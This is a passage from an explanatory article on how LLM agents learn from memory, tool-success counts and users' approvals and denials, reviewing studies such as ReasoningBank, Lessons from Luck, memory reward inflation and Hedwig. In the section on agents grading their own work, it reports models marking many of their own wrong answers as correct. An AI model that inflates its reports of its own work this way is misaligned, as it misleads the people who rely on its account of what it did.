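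The labels were also unreliable, matching the benchmark's own scoring only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. When Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different accuracy, success rates were similar for judges that were 70% to 90% accurate and highest with perfect labels. Accuracy within that range may have mattered little because general advice, such as checking the full order history, is sound even when the run behind it is mislabelled. Label errors might matter more for a narrow lesson about one tool, since a mislabelled run or a chance outcome could lead the agent to record a mistake as advice.

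Comparing several attempts at the same task gives better evidence about why an attempt succeeded or failed. When the agent tried every task five times and a model compared the attempts before writing lessons, the success rate on WebArena with Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 48.8% to 51.8%. A developer's log will rarely contain this many attempts at one task, but it may contain a failed call followed by a successful retry, which allows a similar comparison on a smaller scale.

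### What happens as the memory grows

More memory can make an agent perform worse. In the shopping tests, ReasoningBank scored 49.7% when it retrieved the lessons from one past task, 46.0% with two and 44.4% with four. Luo and colleagues report that letting the memory store grow without limit is also harmful, because errors in old memories spread into new ones.

In *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents*, Shen, Zha and colleagues (2026) studied how to keep a growing memory useful. They use "decocted" to mean boiled down. A model distils runs into lessons, and a program then organises the lessons and retrieves only some of them. They tested this on competition mathematics, online shopping and software repair, mainly with Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance. The agent attempted each training problem four times, and the same model wrote one lesson from all four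 attempts.

Both raw runs and lessons worked better than no memory. Lessons worked better than raw runs for shopping and software, where a run contains long web pages and program output mostly irrelevant to the decision. Raw solutions were slightly better for mathematics. As the program retrieved more material, raw runs sometimes lowered performance. Lessons were less prone to this and took less space.

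The result for shopping and software seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that agents hardly used their condensed lessons. The difference may be that Shen and colleagues asked for very detailed lessons. Their prompt for software lessons requested file paths, function names, search patterns and test commands, which give an agent much more to act on than a general warning.

They then reduced the memory by grouping similar lessons and keeping only the one closest to the centre of each group. The agent performed best with a memory of intermediate size rather than the full memory. Cutting too much removed information it needed, and the best size was hard to know in advance.

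The full memory always contained closer matches to the new task, so similarity alone does not explain the result. Four nearly identical lessons may add little to the first one. Shen and colleagues therefore scored each set of retrieved lessons for both relevance and variety:

score = relevance + λ × diversity

Relevance is the average similarity between the lessons and the request, and diversity is higher when the lessons are less similar to each other. The score predicted improvement best when λ was about 0.6, but the correlation was only 0.25. Diversity probably matters, but the score doesn't explain most of the differences between tasks.

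The lessons are arranged in a tree so that the program retrieves a more varied set. On the shopping tasks, 1,135 lessons formed 8 broad topics and 44 smaller groups. The program picks the five groups closest to the request, and a model chooses useful lessons from them. This performed better than a plain similarity search and drew on more groups. However, the plain search had no model choosing among its results, so the tree may explain only part of the improvement.

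Shen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why good lessons shorten an agent's work:

expected length ≤ (H − I) / h

H is the uncertainty about what the model will write if it has no lessons, and I is the amount by which the lessons reduce it. The formula assumes that each token carries at least h of uncertainty on average. Lessons that rule out many possible approaches increase I, which lowers the limit on the expected length. On the mathematics problems, retrieved lessons reduced uncertainty more than random lessons did in 76% of cases. The formula doesn't measure correctness, and a wrong lesson could also shorten the output if the model follows it confidently.

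### Counting successes

Counts contain much less detail than examples or lessons, but they clearly show how much evidence there is. In the developer's log, tool B's perfect record comes from only two searches, compared with 20 for tool A.

A standard correction is to estimate a tool's reliability as

(successes + 1) / (calls + 2)

This formula follows from a uniform prior, the assumption that every reliability from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the first call. The prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the log. A tool with no calls gets an estimate of 1/2, and after hundreds of calls the two additions hardly change it.

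| Tool | Raw success rate | Estimated reliability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18/20 = 0.90 | 19/22 = 0.86 | 0.70 to 0.97 |
| B | 2/2 = 1.00 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.29 to 0.99 |

The interval contains the true reliability with 95% probability, given the prior and the calls so far. For tool B, the probability that its reliability is below some value x is x³. Setting x³ to 0.025 and 0.975 gives the ends of the interval, 0.29 and 0.99, so tool B could fail most of the time or almost never.

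Tool A is the better choice for a search that has to work. But under the same assumptions there is about a 34% chance that B is more reliable, so the agent shouldn't abandon it. If the agent always used the tool with the higher estimate, it would stop calling B, and B's estimate would stay at 0.75. Four more successes in a row would raise that estimate to 0.875, just above A's. A failure on the next call would lower it to 0.6.

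An agent can reasonably experiment with search tools because a failed search wastes a few seconds and damages nothing, but experimenting the same way would be reckless when pushing code to a shared server. One common method, Thompson sampling, draws a random value from each tool's range of plausible reliabilities and uses the tool with the higher draw. Here it would choose B about a third of the time at first, and less often if B began to fail.

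The order of the two tools also depends on the prior, because tool B has been called only twice. If experience with other search tools suggests that they usually work nine times out of ten, a program might add nine imaginary successes and one imaginary failure instead. Tool A would then score 27/30, or 0.90, and tool B 11/12, or 0.92.

A program can put these estimates in the agent's context, preferably with the number of calls, or use them to choose the tool for the agent. Just-in-time reinforcement learning uses past outcomes to adjust the probabilities of the model's next actions. The correction could also be useful for Sarukkai and colleagues' Q, which is a raw rate, so a stored run that the program has retrieved for only one task gets a perfect score if that task succeeded.

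The counts for tools A and B still measure only whether a call returned without an error. If tool B often returns the wrong file, its record will look excellent unless the counts measure useful results instead. Separate counts for different kinds of search would be more informative, but each would be based on fewer calls.

The two denied pushes to the main branch do not belong in these counts, because neither push ran. With no calls to count, the estimated success rate for pushing to main stays at 1/2. Recording the denials as failures would lower it to 1/4, and the agent might then look for a fault in the server when the only obstacle was the developer's refusal.

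## When do successes and failures teach the wrong lesson?

A search tool that works nine times out of ten will sometimes fail even when it was the right choice. Tool A's two failures in the developer's log are about what you would expect from such a tool in 20 calls. But if the agent writes a lesson after one of those failures, the lesson may be to use a different tool next time.

In psychology, outcome bias means judging a decision by its result instead of by what the person knew when making it. An agent that writes lessons from outcomes can make the same mistake, and a stored lesson can affect many later decisions.

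### Lessons written after bad luck

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether a lesson written after a chance failure changes an agent's next choice. The study used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records or sending invoices. Each task had two tools that did the same job at the same cost, and a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs, and the worse one in 50% to 70%.

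These logs were long enough that one more result could not change which tool had the higher success rate. In one example, the better tool had succeeded 202 times out of 240 and the worse tool 145 times out of 240. Another failure would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the worse tool's 60.4%.

For each task, Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent used one of the tools, and assigned that run either a success or a temporary failure. A model wrote a lesson from the run, following ReasoningBank's instructions with two small changes. A new session of the same model then read the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, and named the tool it would call first. Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers, and Nakayashiki published the design and analysis plan before collecting them.

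The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool, averaged over all eleven.

| Previous run | Lesson from that run | Lesson from the opposite outcome | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Better tool failed by chance | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Worse tool succeeded by luck | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Reading about the failure had little effect without the lesson: models that saw an irrelevant fact instead chose the worse tool only 0.4% of the time. The lesson also had little effect without the failure. When models read the same lesson after a reported success, they chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time. Nakayashiki's main measure removes both of these smaller effects:

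(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

The 95% interval runs from 9.7 to 12.6 points. The lesson contained no new evidence about the tools, because the models already had the log and the previous result. But they knew only that the memory came from earlier runs, so they might have assumed it reflected experience missing from the log.

In half of the tasks, the log included a statement that there had been no outages and that failures were independent, one-off events. The effect was 4.2 points in those tasks and 18.1 points in the others. Without the statement, switching tools after a failure is not clearly wrong, because a recent error may mean that the tool is still broken, so only the 4.2 points measure a clear mistake. The two halves used different tasks, so the comparison doesn't prove that the statement reduced the effect.

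Lucky successes did almost no harm. The same kind of calculation gives an effect of 0.2 points, and the analysis ruled out an effect of 10 points or more. The instructions may explain the difference, because ReasoningBank's prompt for failed runs is worded as if something needs fixing. Nakayashiki did not test this explanation, and the scripted runs also differed in that the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but not for choosing the worse one.

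### Differences between models

The chance failure affected the next decision in six of the eleven models. The effect was largest for Qwen 3.8 Max (35.2 points) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (27.7), followed by Mistral Large 4 (16.6), Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (12.5 each) and Grok 4.7 (10.5). For the other five, the analysis ruled out an effect of 10 points or more. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the relevant tests, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects of 4.7 and 3.1 points. Nakayashiki treats the results for individual models as exploratory.

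In one case, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if one backup tool fails, the agent should try the other before ending the run. That advice is sensible within a run, but the new session applied it to the first choice of the next run and picked a tool that had worked 196 times out of 365 over one that had worked 309 times. After a similar failure, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that one failure was "expected variance" and advised keeping the more reliable tool. Nakayashiki didn't measure how common either kind of lesson was.

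Some models also received a direct order to use the worse tool, with no reason given. Kimi K3 never followed it in 1,024 answers and Grok 4.7 followed it only four times, but lessons written after chance failures affected both models. A developer who tests an agent's memory only by planting bad commands could miss the effect of such lessons.

### Changing the writing instructions

Nakayashiki tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. One also asked the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if it was not. The other used the same neutral instructions after successes and failures, and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change. After a chance failure, asking the model to judge the decision lowered the average rate at which the agent chose the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%, while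 the neutral instructions lowered it to 3.1%.

| Model | Original instructions | Judge the decision | Neutral instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |

Neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4. A more serious limitation is that every failure in the study was due to chance. Instructions that make a model slower to change its preferences could do harm when a tool has broken, and Nakayashiki did not test this. Waiting for a few more results would often distinguish a broken tool from one that failed by chance. If a tool works 84% of the time and its failures are independent, the chance that its next three calls all fail is about 0.4%.

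The models named a tool without running it, and each read a single lesson once. A working agent may have dozens of lessons and no reliable log to compare them with, so the effect could be larger or smaller in practice. Each model also read only its own lessons, so the test cannot separate bad writing from bad reading. No version of the test repeated the failure without advice, so repetition alone might explain part of the effect. Nakayashiki used language models for most of the work, including the reviews, and no outside person has assessed the study.

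### Results that the log does not contain

A log records only the results of actions the agent took. If tool A finds a file, the log doesn't show whether tool B would have found it too. In Nakayashiki's test, the models had hundreds of results for both tools. A new agent has only a few, and it gains results only for the tools it chooses.

Suppose the developer installs two new search tools, C and D. C works 90% of the time and D works 60% of the time, but the agent doesn't know this and always uses the tool with the better record. It tries C first, and that call has a 10% chance of failing. If it fails, C's recorded success rate is zero, so the agent switches to D. Once D succeeds, its recorded rate stays above zero, and the agent never calls C again. About 40 of every 100 searches then fail instead of 10.

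The reliability estimate from the previous section reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. After its failure, C has an estimate of 1/3, while D starts at 1/2. If the agent stays with D when the two are tied, it returns to C only when D's estimate falls below 1/3. This requires D's failures to reach twice its successes plus two. Each failure moves D one step closer to that point, and each success moves it two steps further away. If r is the chance that D ever gets one step closer than it is now, then

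r = 0.4 + 0.6r³

The solution is r ≈ 0.457. D starts two steps away, so its chance of ever getting there is r², or about 21%. The agent abandons C permanently in the other 79% of cases. Since C fails its first call one time in ten, an agent that tries C first has about an 8% chance of getting stuck with the worse tool in this way.

Early bad luck with a tool is harder to correct than early good luck. An agent keeps using a poor tool that had a lucky start, so later failures lower its estimate of the tool. But if a good tool looks poor at first, the agent stops using it and gets no new results that could improve the tool's record.

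The usual remedy is to try the neglected option occasionally. If the agent uses C for one search in 20, three successes in a row would raise C's estimated success rate to 2/3, above D's likely 0.6, after about 60 searches. If the agent was right to avoid C, and C worked only 30% of the time, the trials would cause only about 1.5 extra failures per 100 searches.

Occasional trials are too risky for actions with real effects, such as pushing to the main branch or sending an email that the agent can't take back. The agent could test some of these actions on a copy of the project or a separate server. For the others, it may have to accept not knowing how well they work. The developer's two denials kept the agent from seeing what would have happened, but they don't give it permission to try the action to find out.

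### Copying past mistakes

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson when a bad result is logged as a success. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output tended to resemble the stored output. They call this experience-following. It helps when the stored output is correct, but if that output is wrong, the agent may repeat the error and store the result as another bad example for later tasks.

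The experiments covered three agents: one that answered questions about health records by writing code, one that planned a car's path, and one that identified attacks on a network. Each started with 100 or 180 examples and used one of four rules for adding its own work to them.

| What the program adds to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
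| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that a language model accepts | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that passes a strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything lowered performance on health records and driving, and made almost no difference to the network agent. The strict check worked best for all three agents. Xiong and colleagues call this check human evaluation, but they simulated it by comparing the agent's work with the correct answer. A user who approves work without looking closely would be much less reliable.

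Wrong labels can also make the program delete good records. One method removed a record if the agent tended to do badly after retrieving it. With the strict check, these deletions raised the score on health records from 38.9% to 42.7%, but with the language model's labels, they lowered the network agent's score from 60.7% to 53.1%. Most of these tests used GPT-4o-mini, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models.

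Written lessons can spread errors even after the original record is gone. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle in which an agent learns a faulty rule from its runs, acts on it, and then learns the same error from the new runs. They propose storing only the runs and outcomes and writing new guidance for each task. They report that this design led to more successes on new tasks than the other memory designs they tested and used the fewest model calls on average. Keeping the original records also lets a program discard a bad lesson without losing the evidence behind it.

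### Agents that grade their own work

Outside a benchmark, an agent often has no correct answer to check against, so the same model may do the work and grade it. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions and then grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. The checking method differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them.

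Checking answers against outside evidence worked better than having a stronger model grade them. Asadolahi and colleagues had several judges regrade Haiku's stored answers and measured how well the grades correlated with the truth. The correlation for GPT-5.4 was 0.29, and its errors tended to fall on the same answers that Haiku had overrated. Averaging three judges' grades didn't remove this shared bias. A checker that looked up outside evidence reached 0.76, and its errors were almost unrelated to Haiku's.

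This may explain why label errors seemed to matter less in the ReasoningBank tests with simulated judges. A simulated judge's errors don't necessarily occur on the answers the agent is most confident in.

Asadolahi and colleagues also modelled how false successes build up in memory:

p = eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s), with e = e₀ + κp

Here p is the share of trusted memories that are wrong, and e is the agent's error rate. The agent accepts a wrong answer with probability ℓ and a right one with probability s. Its error rate would be e₀ if every trusted memory were right, and κ measures how much wrong memories raise it. Because p appears in both equations, more wrong memories cause more errors, which add more wrong memories.

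They estimated these values for an agent that answers questions by writing database queries: ℓ = 0.76, s = 0.90, e₀ = 0.32 and κ = 0.38. If wrong memories had no effect on later answers, 28% of the trusted memories would be wrong. With that effect included, the model predicts 45%, close to the 42% they observed. A good grade made the agent more likely to rely on a memory but no more likely to retrieve it, because retrieval depended only on similarity.

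The researchers then lowered the grade of a stored query if it failed any of three checks. The first flagged queries that crashed, timed out or gave inconsistent results, and the second flagged those that returned nothing when the question required an answer. The third flagged queries that searched for a name absent from the question, since the agent might have copied the name from an old memory. About 90% of the flagged queries were wrong.

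On 1,534 questions, the agent without memory answered 52.4% correctly. Self-graded memory raised this to 54.0%, and correcting the grades raised it to 56.9%. The false successes had therefore reduced memory's benefit but did not eliminate it. These are averages of only two runs, and the gain from correcting the grades was 1.9 points in one and 3.9 in the other. A coding agent could use similar evidence, such as whether its code compiles and passes the project's tests.

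### The order of the tasks

Accurate labels do not guarantee useful lessons. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) retested AWM and ReasoningBank with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, using the benchmark's own success labels instead of a model's judgement. On WebArena, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 54.8% to 56.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. When they shuffled the tasks, the agent with ReasoningBank did 4.5 points worse than the agent with no memory.

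The benchmark's usual order begins with easier tasks. The agent without memory completed about 75% of the early tasks but less than 40% of many later ones. The usual order may therefore let an agent collect sound lessons before it reaches the hard tasks, whereas a developer's requests won't arrive with the easier ones first.

Memory also made results less consistent. Ye and colleagues ran each test three times and compared the variation with and without memory. Three runs give a poor estimate of variation in any one case, but it was higher with memory in 17 of 24 comparisons. On 180 tasks involving a code-hosting site, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

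An early accident can have a lasting effect because later lessons build on it. In some map tasks, the site was slow to load, so the agent estimated distances with the Haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a globe. This sometimes produced an acceptable answer, and the agent then stored the method and reused it in later tasks, more often when it had stored it early. Lucky successes had almost no effect in Nakayashiki's study, but the models there, unlike the map agent, had a log showing that the other tool was better.

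Other lessons suited a different environment, such as advice to use programming interfaces when the agent could only use a browser, or to ask for confirmation when no user was there to answer. Errors in the benchmark's checker also produced false lessons. Ye and colleagues gave the lesson-writing model more detail about how the benchmark scored each task, which actions had failed and what the agent could do. In one shuffled order, this raised the success rate from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the 54.8% without memory.

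### Judging how the agent worked

A success label treats a direct solution and a lucky one as equal. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Feedback*, proposed scoring the quality of a run as well as its result:

loss = (1 − y) + (1 − Q)

Here y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and a lower loss is better. Q falls from 1 towards 0 as problems accumulate:

Q = exp(−length penalty − invalid share − loop penalty − early-error penalty)

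The length penalty applies to runs longer than average for the task. The invalid share is the fraction of actions that the environment could not carry out, and the loop penalty counts repeated sequences. The early-error penalty is larger when the first error comes sooner. For example, a successful run of average length might have 20 steps, four of them invalid, with the first error at step 4. Its Q is exp(−0.2 − 0.8), or about 0.37, so its loss is 0.63.

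The researchers ran each training task several times with retrieved experience and several times without it. If the runs with experience had a lower loss, the program raised that experience's usefulness score. An ordinary log lacks this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the agent would have succeeded without help from memory. When choosing what to retrieve, the program also gave a bonus to experience it had rarely used, much like occasionally trying a neglected tool.

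They tested the method on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average success rate was 85.3%, compared with 80.8% for the best existing method, MemRL. With Qwen3.5-Flash, it was 85.0%, compared with 76.4%. Part of the improvement came from also showing the agent whole successful runs. In a further test on the household tasks, they removed those examples and changed how the program used quality and outcomes.

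| What guides the memory | DeepSeek, familiar tasks | DeepSeek, new tasks | Qwen, familiar tasks | Qwen, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity and run quality | 91.4% | 89.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| Similarity and success only | 78.8% | 79.4% | 76.9% | 82.3% |
| Similarity alone | 84.8% | 83.1% | 76.0% | 78.1% |

For DeepSeek, ranking experience by success alone worked worse than not ranking it by usefulness at all. Zhang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek succeeded so often that success was a poor indicator of which experience had helped. For Qwen, success was a useful signal, though weaker than run quality.

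The quality score still ranks a lucky success above a sound decision that failed by chance, because a successful run always has a loss below 1 and a failed run always has a loss of at least 1. Q measures how smoothly the agent worked, so an agent that makes no invalid moves can score well even if it chose the less reliable tool. The repeated runs with and without experience separate luck from skill better, but they require tasks that the agent can safely repeat.

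## How can an agent learn from a user's approvals and denials?

When a user denies an action, the agent can learn only from the verdict, which may be a single click. The developer's agent has to work out from two such clicks what to do the next time it has code to publish, and whether to go ahead or ask first.

One approach is to put the user's past approvals and denials in a language model's context and have it predict the next one. Another is to train a small statistical model on them, separate from the language model, and let that model decide what the agent may do. An earlier method learned from people's edits to a draft, which are more informative than approvals and denials.

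### Inferring a preference from an edit

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) studies writing assistants whose users correct a draft before using it. An edit is more informative than a denial because it shows what the user wanted instead, not only what they didn't want. The paper's general approach is PRELUDE, mentioned earlier, and CIPHER is the method that implements it.

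When a request arrives, CIPHER compares embeddings to find the most similar past requests and collects the preference stored with each one. A language model merges these into one description, such as "bullet points, brief", which the program adds to the prompt. The agent writes a draft and the user edits it. The program then measures the edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the draft into the user's version.

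If the distance between the draft and the user's edited version is above a set limit, CIPHER has a model read both and write down a preference that would explain the changes. If the distance is small, CIPHER stores the preference description it used for the draft. It doesn't ask the model to explain an unedited draft, because the model would write that the user has no preference. CIPHER therefore treats an unedited draft as approval of the description used to write it.

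Gao and colleagues tested this on summaries and emails, for 200 rounds each, with GPT-4 playing the user. The simulated user wanted different styles for different sources, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and questions and answers for film reviews, and the agent didn't know which source a text came from. CIPHER's drafts needed less editing than those of the other methods tested. But every edit in this test came from a fixed preference, whereas a real user might change a sentence to correct a fact.

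### Predicting the user's next answer

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested whether a model could answer permission requests for a user. They are a different team from the one at Meta that built the reminder system. They recruited 205 people in the United States and removed two for invalid responses. Participants imagined they were training a personal assistant and read short scenarios. In one, the user asks for last year's tax filing, and a tax tool requests the user's social security number.

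Each participant answered 20 permission questions on subjects such as health, travel and finance. For each piece of data, they could choose to share it always, share it once, refuse once or refuse always. Choosing either "once" option meant the assistant should ask again next time.

The predictor was o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, with its weights unchanged. Its context contained the person's past decisions, each with the request, the tool, the type of data and the verdict. It also included their age group, education, gender, and self-reported AI use and concern for privacy. The model answered "allow" or "deny" and gave a confidence score.

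A second version added information from similar users through collaborative filtering, a technique that shops use to recommend products. A separate model learned a list of numbers for each user and each request, then multiplied the two lists together to score how likely the user was to allow the request. The program gave o3-mini this model's most confident predictions, which covered 35.0% of requests, as extra examples. Including less confident predictions made the results worse. Even without them, o3-mini tended to follow the examples when they were wrong.

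The test data contained 7,563 decisions from 181 people, who allowed 5,244 of the requests. A program that always predicted "allow" would be right 69.3% of the time.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Share of denied requests it allowed | Share of allowed requests it denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | 69.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Similar users only | 83.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| The user's own history | 84.4% | 17.9% | 14.6% |
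| Own history and similar users | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

Adding similar users raised accuracy by only 0.7 points, about as much as the results varied between parts of the test. The improvement over always allowing was much larger, at 15 to 16 points. Even so, the best predictor allowed 15.2% of the 2,319 requests that people had denied, so the assistant would have shared about 350 pieces of data against users' wishes.

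The false-allow rate matters more than accuracy when most verdicts are approvals. The developer's log has 18 verdicts, 16 of them approvals. A program that approved everything would match 89% of the verdicts but would allow every push to the main branch.

Wu and colleagues also varied how much of each person's history the predictor could read.

| Past queries in the context | Share of denied requests it allowed | Share of allowed requests it denied |
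|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1 to 4 | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 2 to 8 | 21.2% | 16.4% |
| 3 to 12 | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| 4 to 16 | 15.2% | 14.8% |

With no history, the predictor was 66.9% accurate, slightly less than always allowing, although it did stop most of the unwanted sharing. One to four past queries raised accuracy to 77.7%. A query can involve several pieces of data, so the predictor had more decisions to learn from than queries. From the first few queries, it mostly learned to refuse less often. The false-allow rate fell more slowly and was still falling at the end of the history.

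These are averages, and accuracy varied widely between users. The predictor matched every decision for 12.7% of users, but it averaged only 69.7% accuracy for the least predictable fifth, no better than always allowing requests would score across all users. It was also far too strict about some kinds of data, refusing 87.5% of the requests for payment details that users had allowed.

### Learning to over-share

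A prediction in this test is correct if it matches the person's decision, whether or not that decision was wise. The researchers decided in advance which data each task needed. They added unneeded data to a quarter of the permission questions and warned participants throughout that the assistant might ask for too much.

97.0% of participants shared unnecessary data at least once. They shared it about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed it, and about 38% of the time when they had correctly identified it as unnecessary. People were more careful with sensitive data, and withheld their social security number in 46.3% of cases where the task needed it.

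If someone has approved sharing unnecessary data, an accurate predictor will keep approving similar requests, and this kind of test will count those approvals as correct. Wu and colleagues didn't measure how often this happened. The examples from similar users could make the problem worse, because the predictor could repeat those users' over-sharing for someone who has never faced the choice.

More history won't solve this, because the extra records contain the same habit. It would be better to check separately whether the task needs the data before predicting whether the user would allow it.

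### Leaving uncertain requests to the user

The predictor can decide only the requests where its confidence is high enough and leave the rest to the user. When Wu and colleagues tested this, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but the predictor decided just 25.9% of requests. Out of 100 requests, it would decide about 26, get one or two of those wrong, and ask the user about the other 74.

Whether that is a good trade depends on what a mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the user would approve an action, L the cost of taking the action when the user doesn't want it, and c the cost of interrupting to ask. Going ahead costs (1 − p)L on average, so the agent should ask whenever

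p < 1 − c/L

If an unwanted action is ten times as bad as an interruption, the agent should ask when p is below 90%, and if it is a thousand times as bad, when p is below 99.9%. The developer can undo an unwanted commit in a few seconds, so the agent can commit on fairly weak evidence. A bad push to the main branch could disrupt several colleagues' work for an afternoon. A single threshold will therefore be too strict for some actions and too loose for others. Wu and colleagues suggest setting separate thresholds for different users and subjects.

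The rule works only if p is accurate, and a language model's stated confidence may be a poor estimate. When o3-mini had only the user's own history, its predictions with a confidence of about 0.90 or more covered 18.8% of requests and were right 89.9% of the time. The separate model of similar users, using a confidence measure calculated from its own scores, covered 27.3% of requests and was right 95.8% of the time. Unlike o3-mini, however, it can't score a type of data it has never seen.

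The test also omitted every answer in which the participant wanted the assistant to ask again. These were more than half of all answers when the task needed the data. The test therefore didn't measure whether the predictor could recognise when a person wanted to be asked, and the accuracy figures apply only to requests on which people had already decided.

### A classifier that learns when to ask

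In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a coding agent in which a separate program learns when to interrupt. They first surveyed 21 software engineers who use coding agents. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that slip past review, but most didn't want constant questions, and 11 preferred the agent to check in only at key milestones.

Hedwig uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model and handles two kinds of feedback separately. When the developer corrects the agent in words, Hedwig stores the correction as a short text and retrieves it for related tasks, much as Decision Context does. Approvals and denials instead train a small classifier that scores each action the agent proposes, but the language model never sees these scores.

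The classifier is a logistic regression over 13 features of the proposed action. These include the size of the change, how much of the project it could affect, whether it touches security, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. In its standard form, a logistic regression calculates

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·x))

where x is the list of features and w is a list of weights (separate from the language model's). After each verdict, it changes the weights by

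η(y − p)x

Here y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial, and η is a small number that sets the learning speed. Denying an action that scored 0.9 changes the weights nine times as much as denying one that scored 0.1, because the denial of the higher-scoring action was less expected. Since a new project has no approvals or denials yet, the classifier starts with weights trained on invented decisions. It then keeps separate weights for each project.

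Before the classifier scores an action, the program checks it against fixed rules, such as a ban on writing to the folder that holds the live system's settings. If no rule applies, the score determines what happens. In the researchers' demonstration, an action scoring above 0.90 ran silently. One scoring between 0.20 and 0.90 also ran, but the program noted it in a summary for the developer. Only an action scoring below 0.20 had to wait for approval. The language model could also pause for the developer's input independently of the classifier, for example when it had to choose between two designs.

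These thresholds are very permissive. If the score is close to the true chance of approval, an action the developer would refuse seven times out of ten still goes ahead. Under the rule above, asking only below 0.20 makes sense if an unwanted action is just 1.25 times as bad as an interruption. That might hold for an edit the developer will see in the summary and can reverse, but 0.20 would be a bad threshold for pushes to a shared server.

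The test of Hedwig used two invented developers. The cautious one had denied every change to interfaces, data models and settings, and the permissive one had approved 19 of 20 actions. Hedwig learned from 20 decisions for each developer, repeated three times, and then carried out two small programming tasks involving 11 changes to files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did the same tasks with the developer's wishes written in CLAUDE.md. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged which changes called for a check-in, choosing four for the cautious developer and none for the permissive one.

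| Agent and persona | Check-ins | Needed check-ins it made | Unneeded check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig, cautious history | 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Claude Code, cautious instructions | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Claude Code, no instructions | 0 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| Hedwig, permissive history | 4 | None needed | 4 |
| Claude Code, permissive instructions | 0 | None needed | 0 |

Hedwig caught two changes that Claude Code made without asking, even though its instructions told it to ask. This is a useful example of a classifier catching what a written instruction missed, but it is limited evidence because the researchers ran each condition once, no real developer took part, and a different judge might have chosen different changes.

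The table is also weak evidence that Hedwig learned from the verdicts. The two personas differed by only two check-ins, and Hedwig still asked four unnecessary questions after 19 approvals out of 20. A separate fixed rule, rather than the classifier, may explain some of the difference, because it relaxes Hedwig's planning checks once the approval rate reaches 90%.

One of the reported weights also seems to have moved in the wrong direction. Shukla and colleagues say that an increase in a weight makes automatic approval more likely. Yet the weight on risky kinds of change rose for the cautious persona, who had refused such changes, and fell for the permissive one. Either the paper gives the wrong sign for this feature or the classifier learned the opposite of what it should have.

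### Choosing actions from positive and negative feedback

Hedwig's classifier decides whether a proposed action needs approval. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to choose the action itself. The system, FABLE, selects which memory the agent reads, which tool it uses and how it replies. A program turns these choices into instructions for the language model. The feedback is a single number from −1 to 1.

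A user who dislikes a result doesn't say which of the agent's choices caused it. FABLE therefore describes each action by its parts and pairs of parts. If the user reacts badly after the agent asks a clarifying question, FABLE lowers its estimate for every action that includes such a question, whatever tool the action uses. Over many interactions, a part that keeps appearing alongside bad feedback ends up with a low estimate.

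FABLE starts with a default score for each action, minus a cost for things like slow tools and interruptions. It learns only how the user differs from that default. After each piece of feedback, it updates two quantities:

Λ ← Λ + φφᵀ/σ²

h ← h + φ(y − b)/σ²

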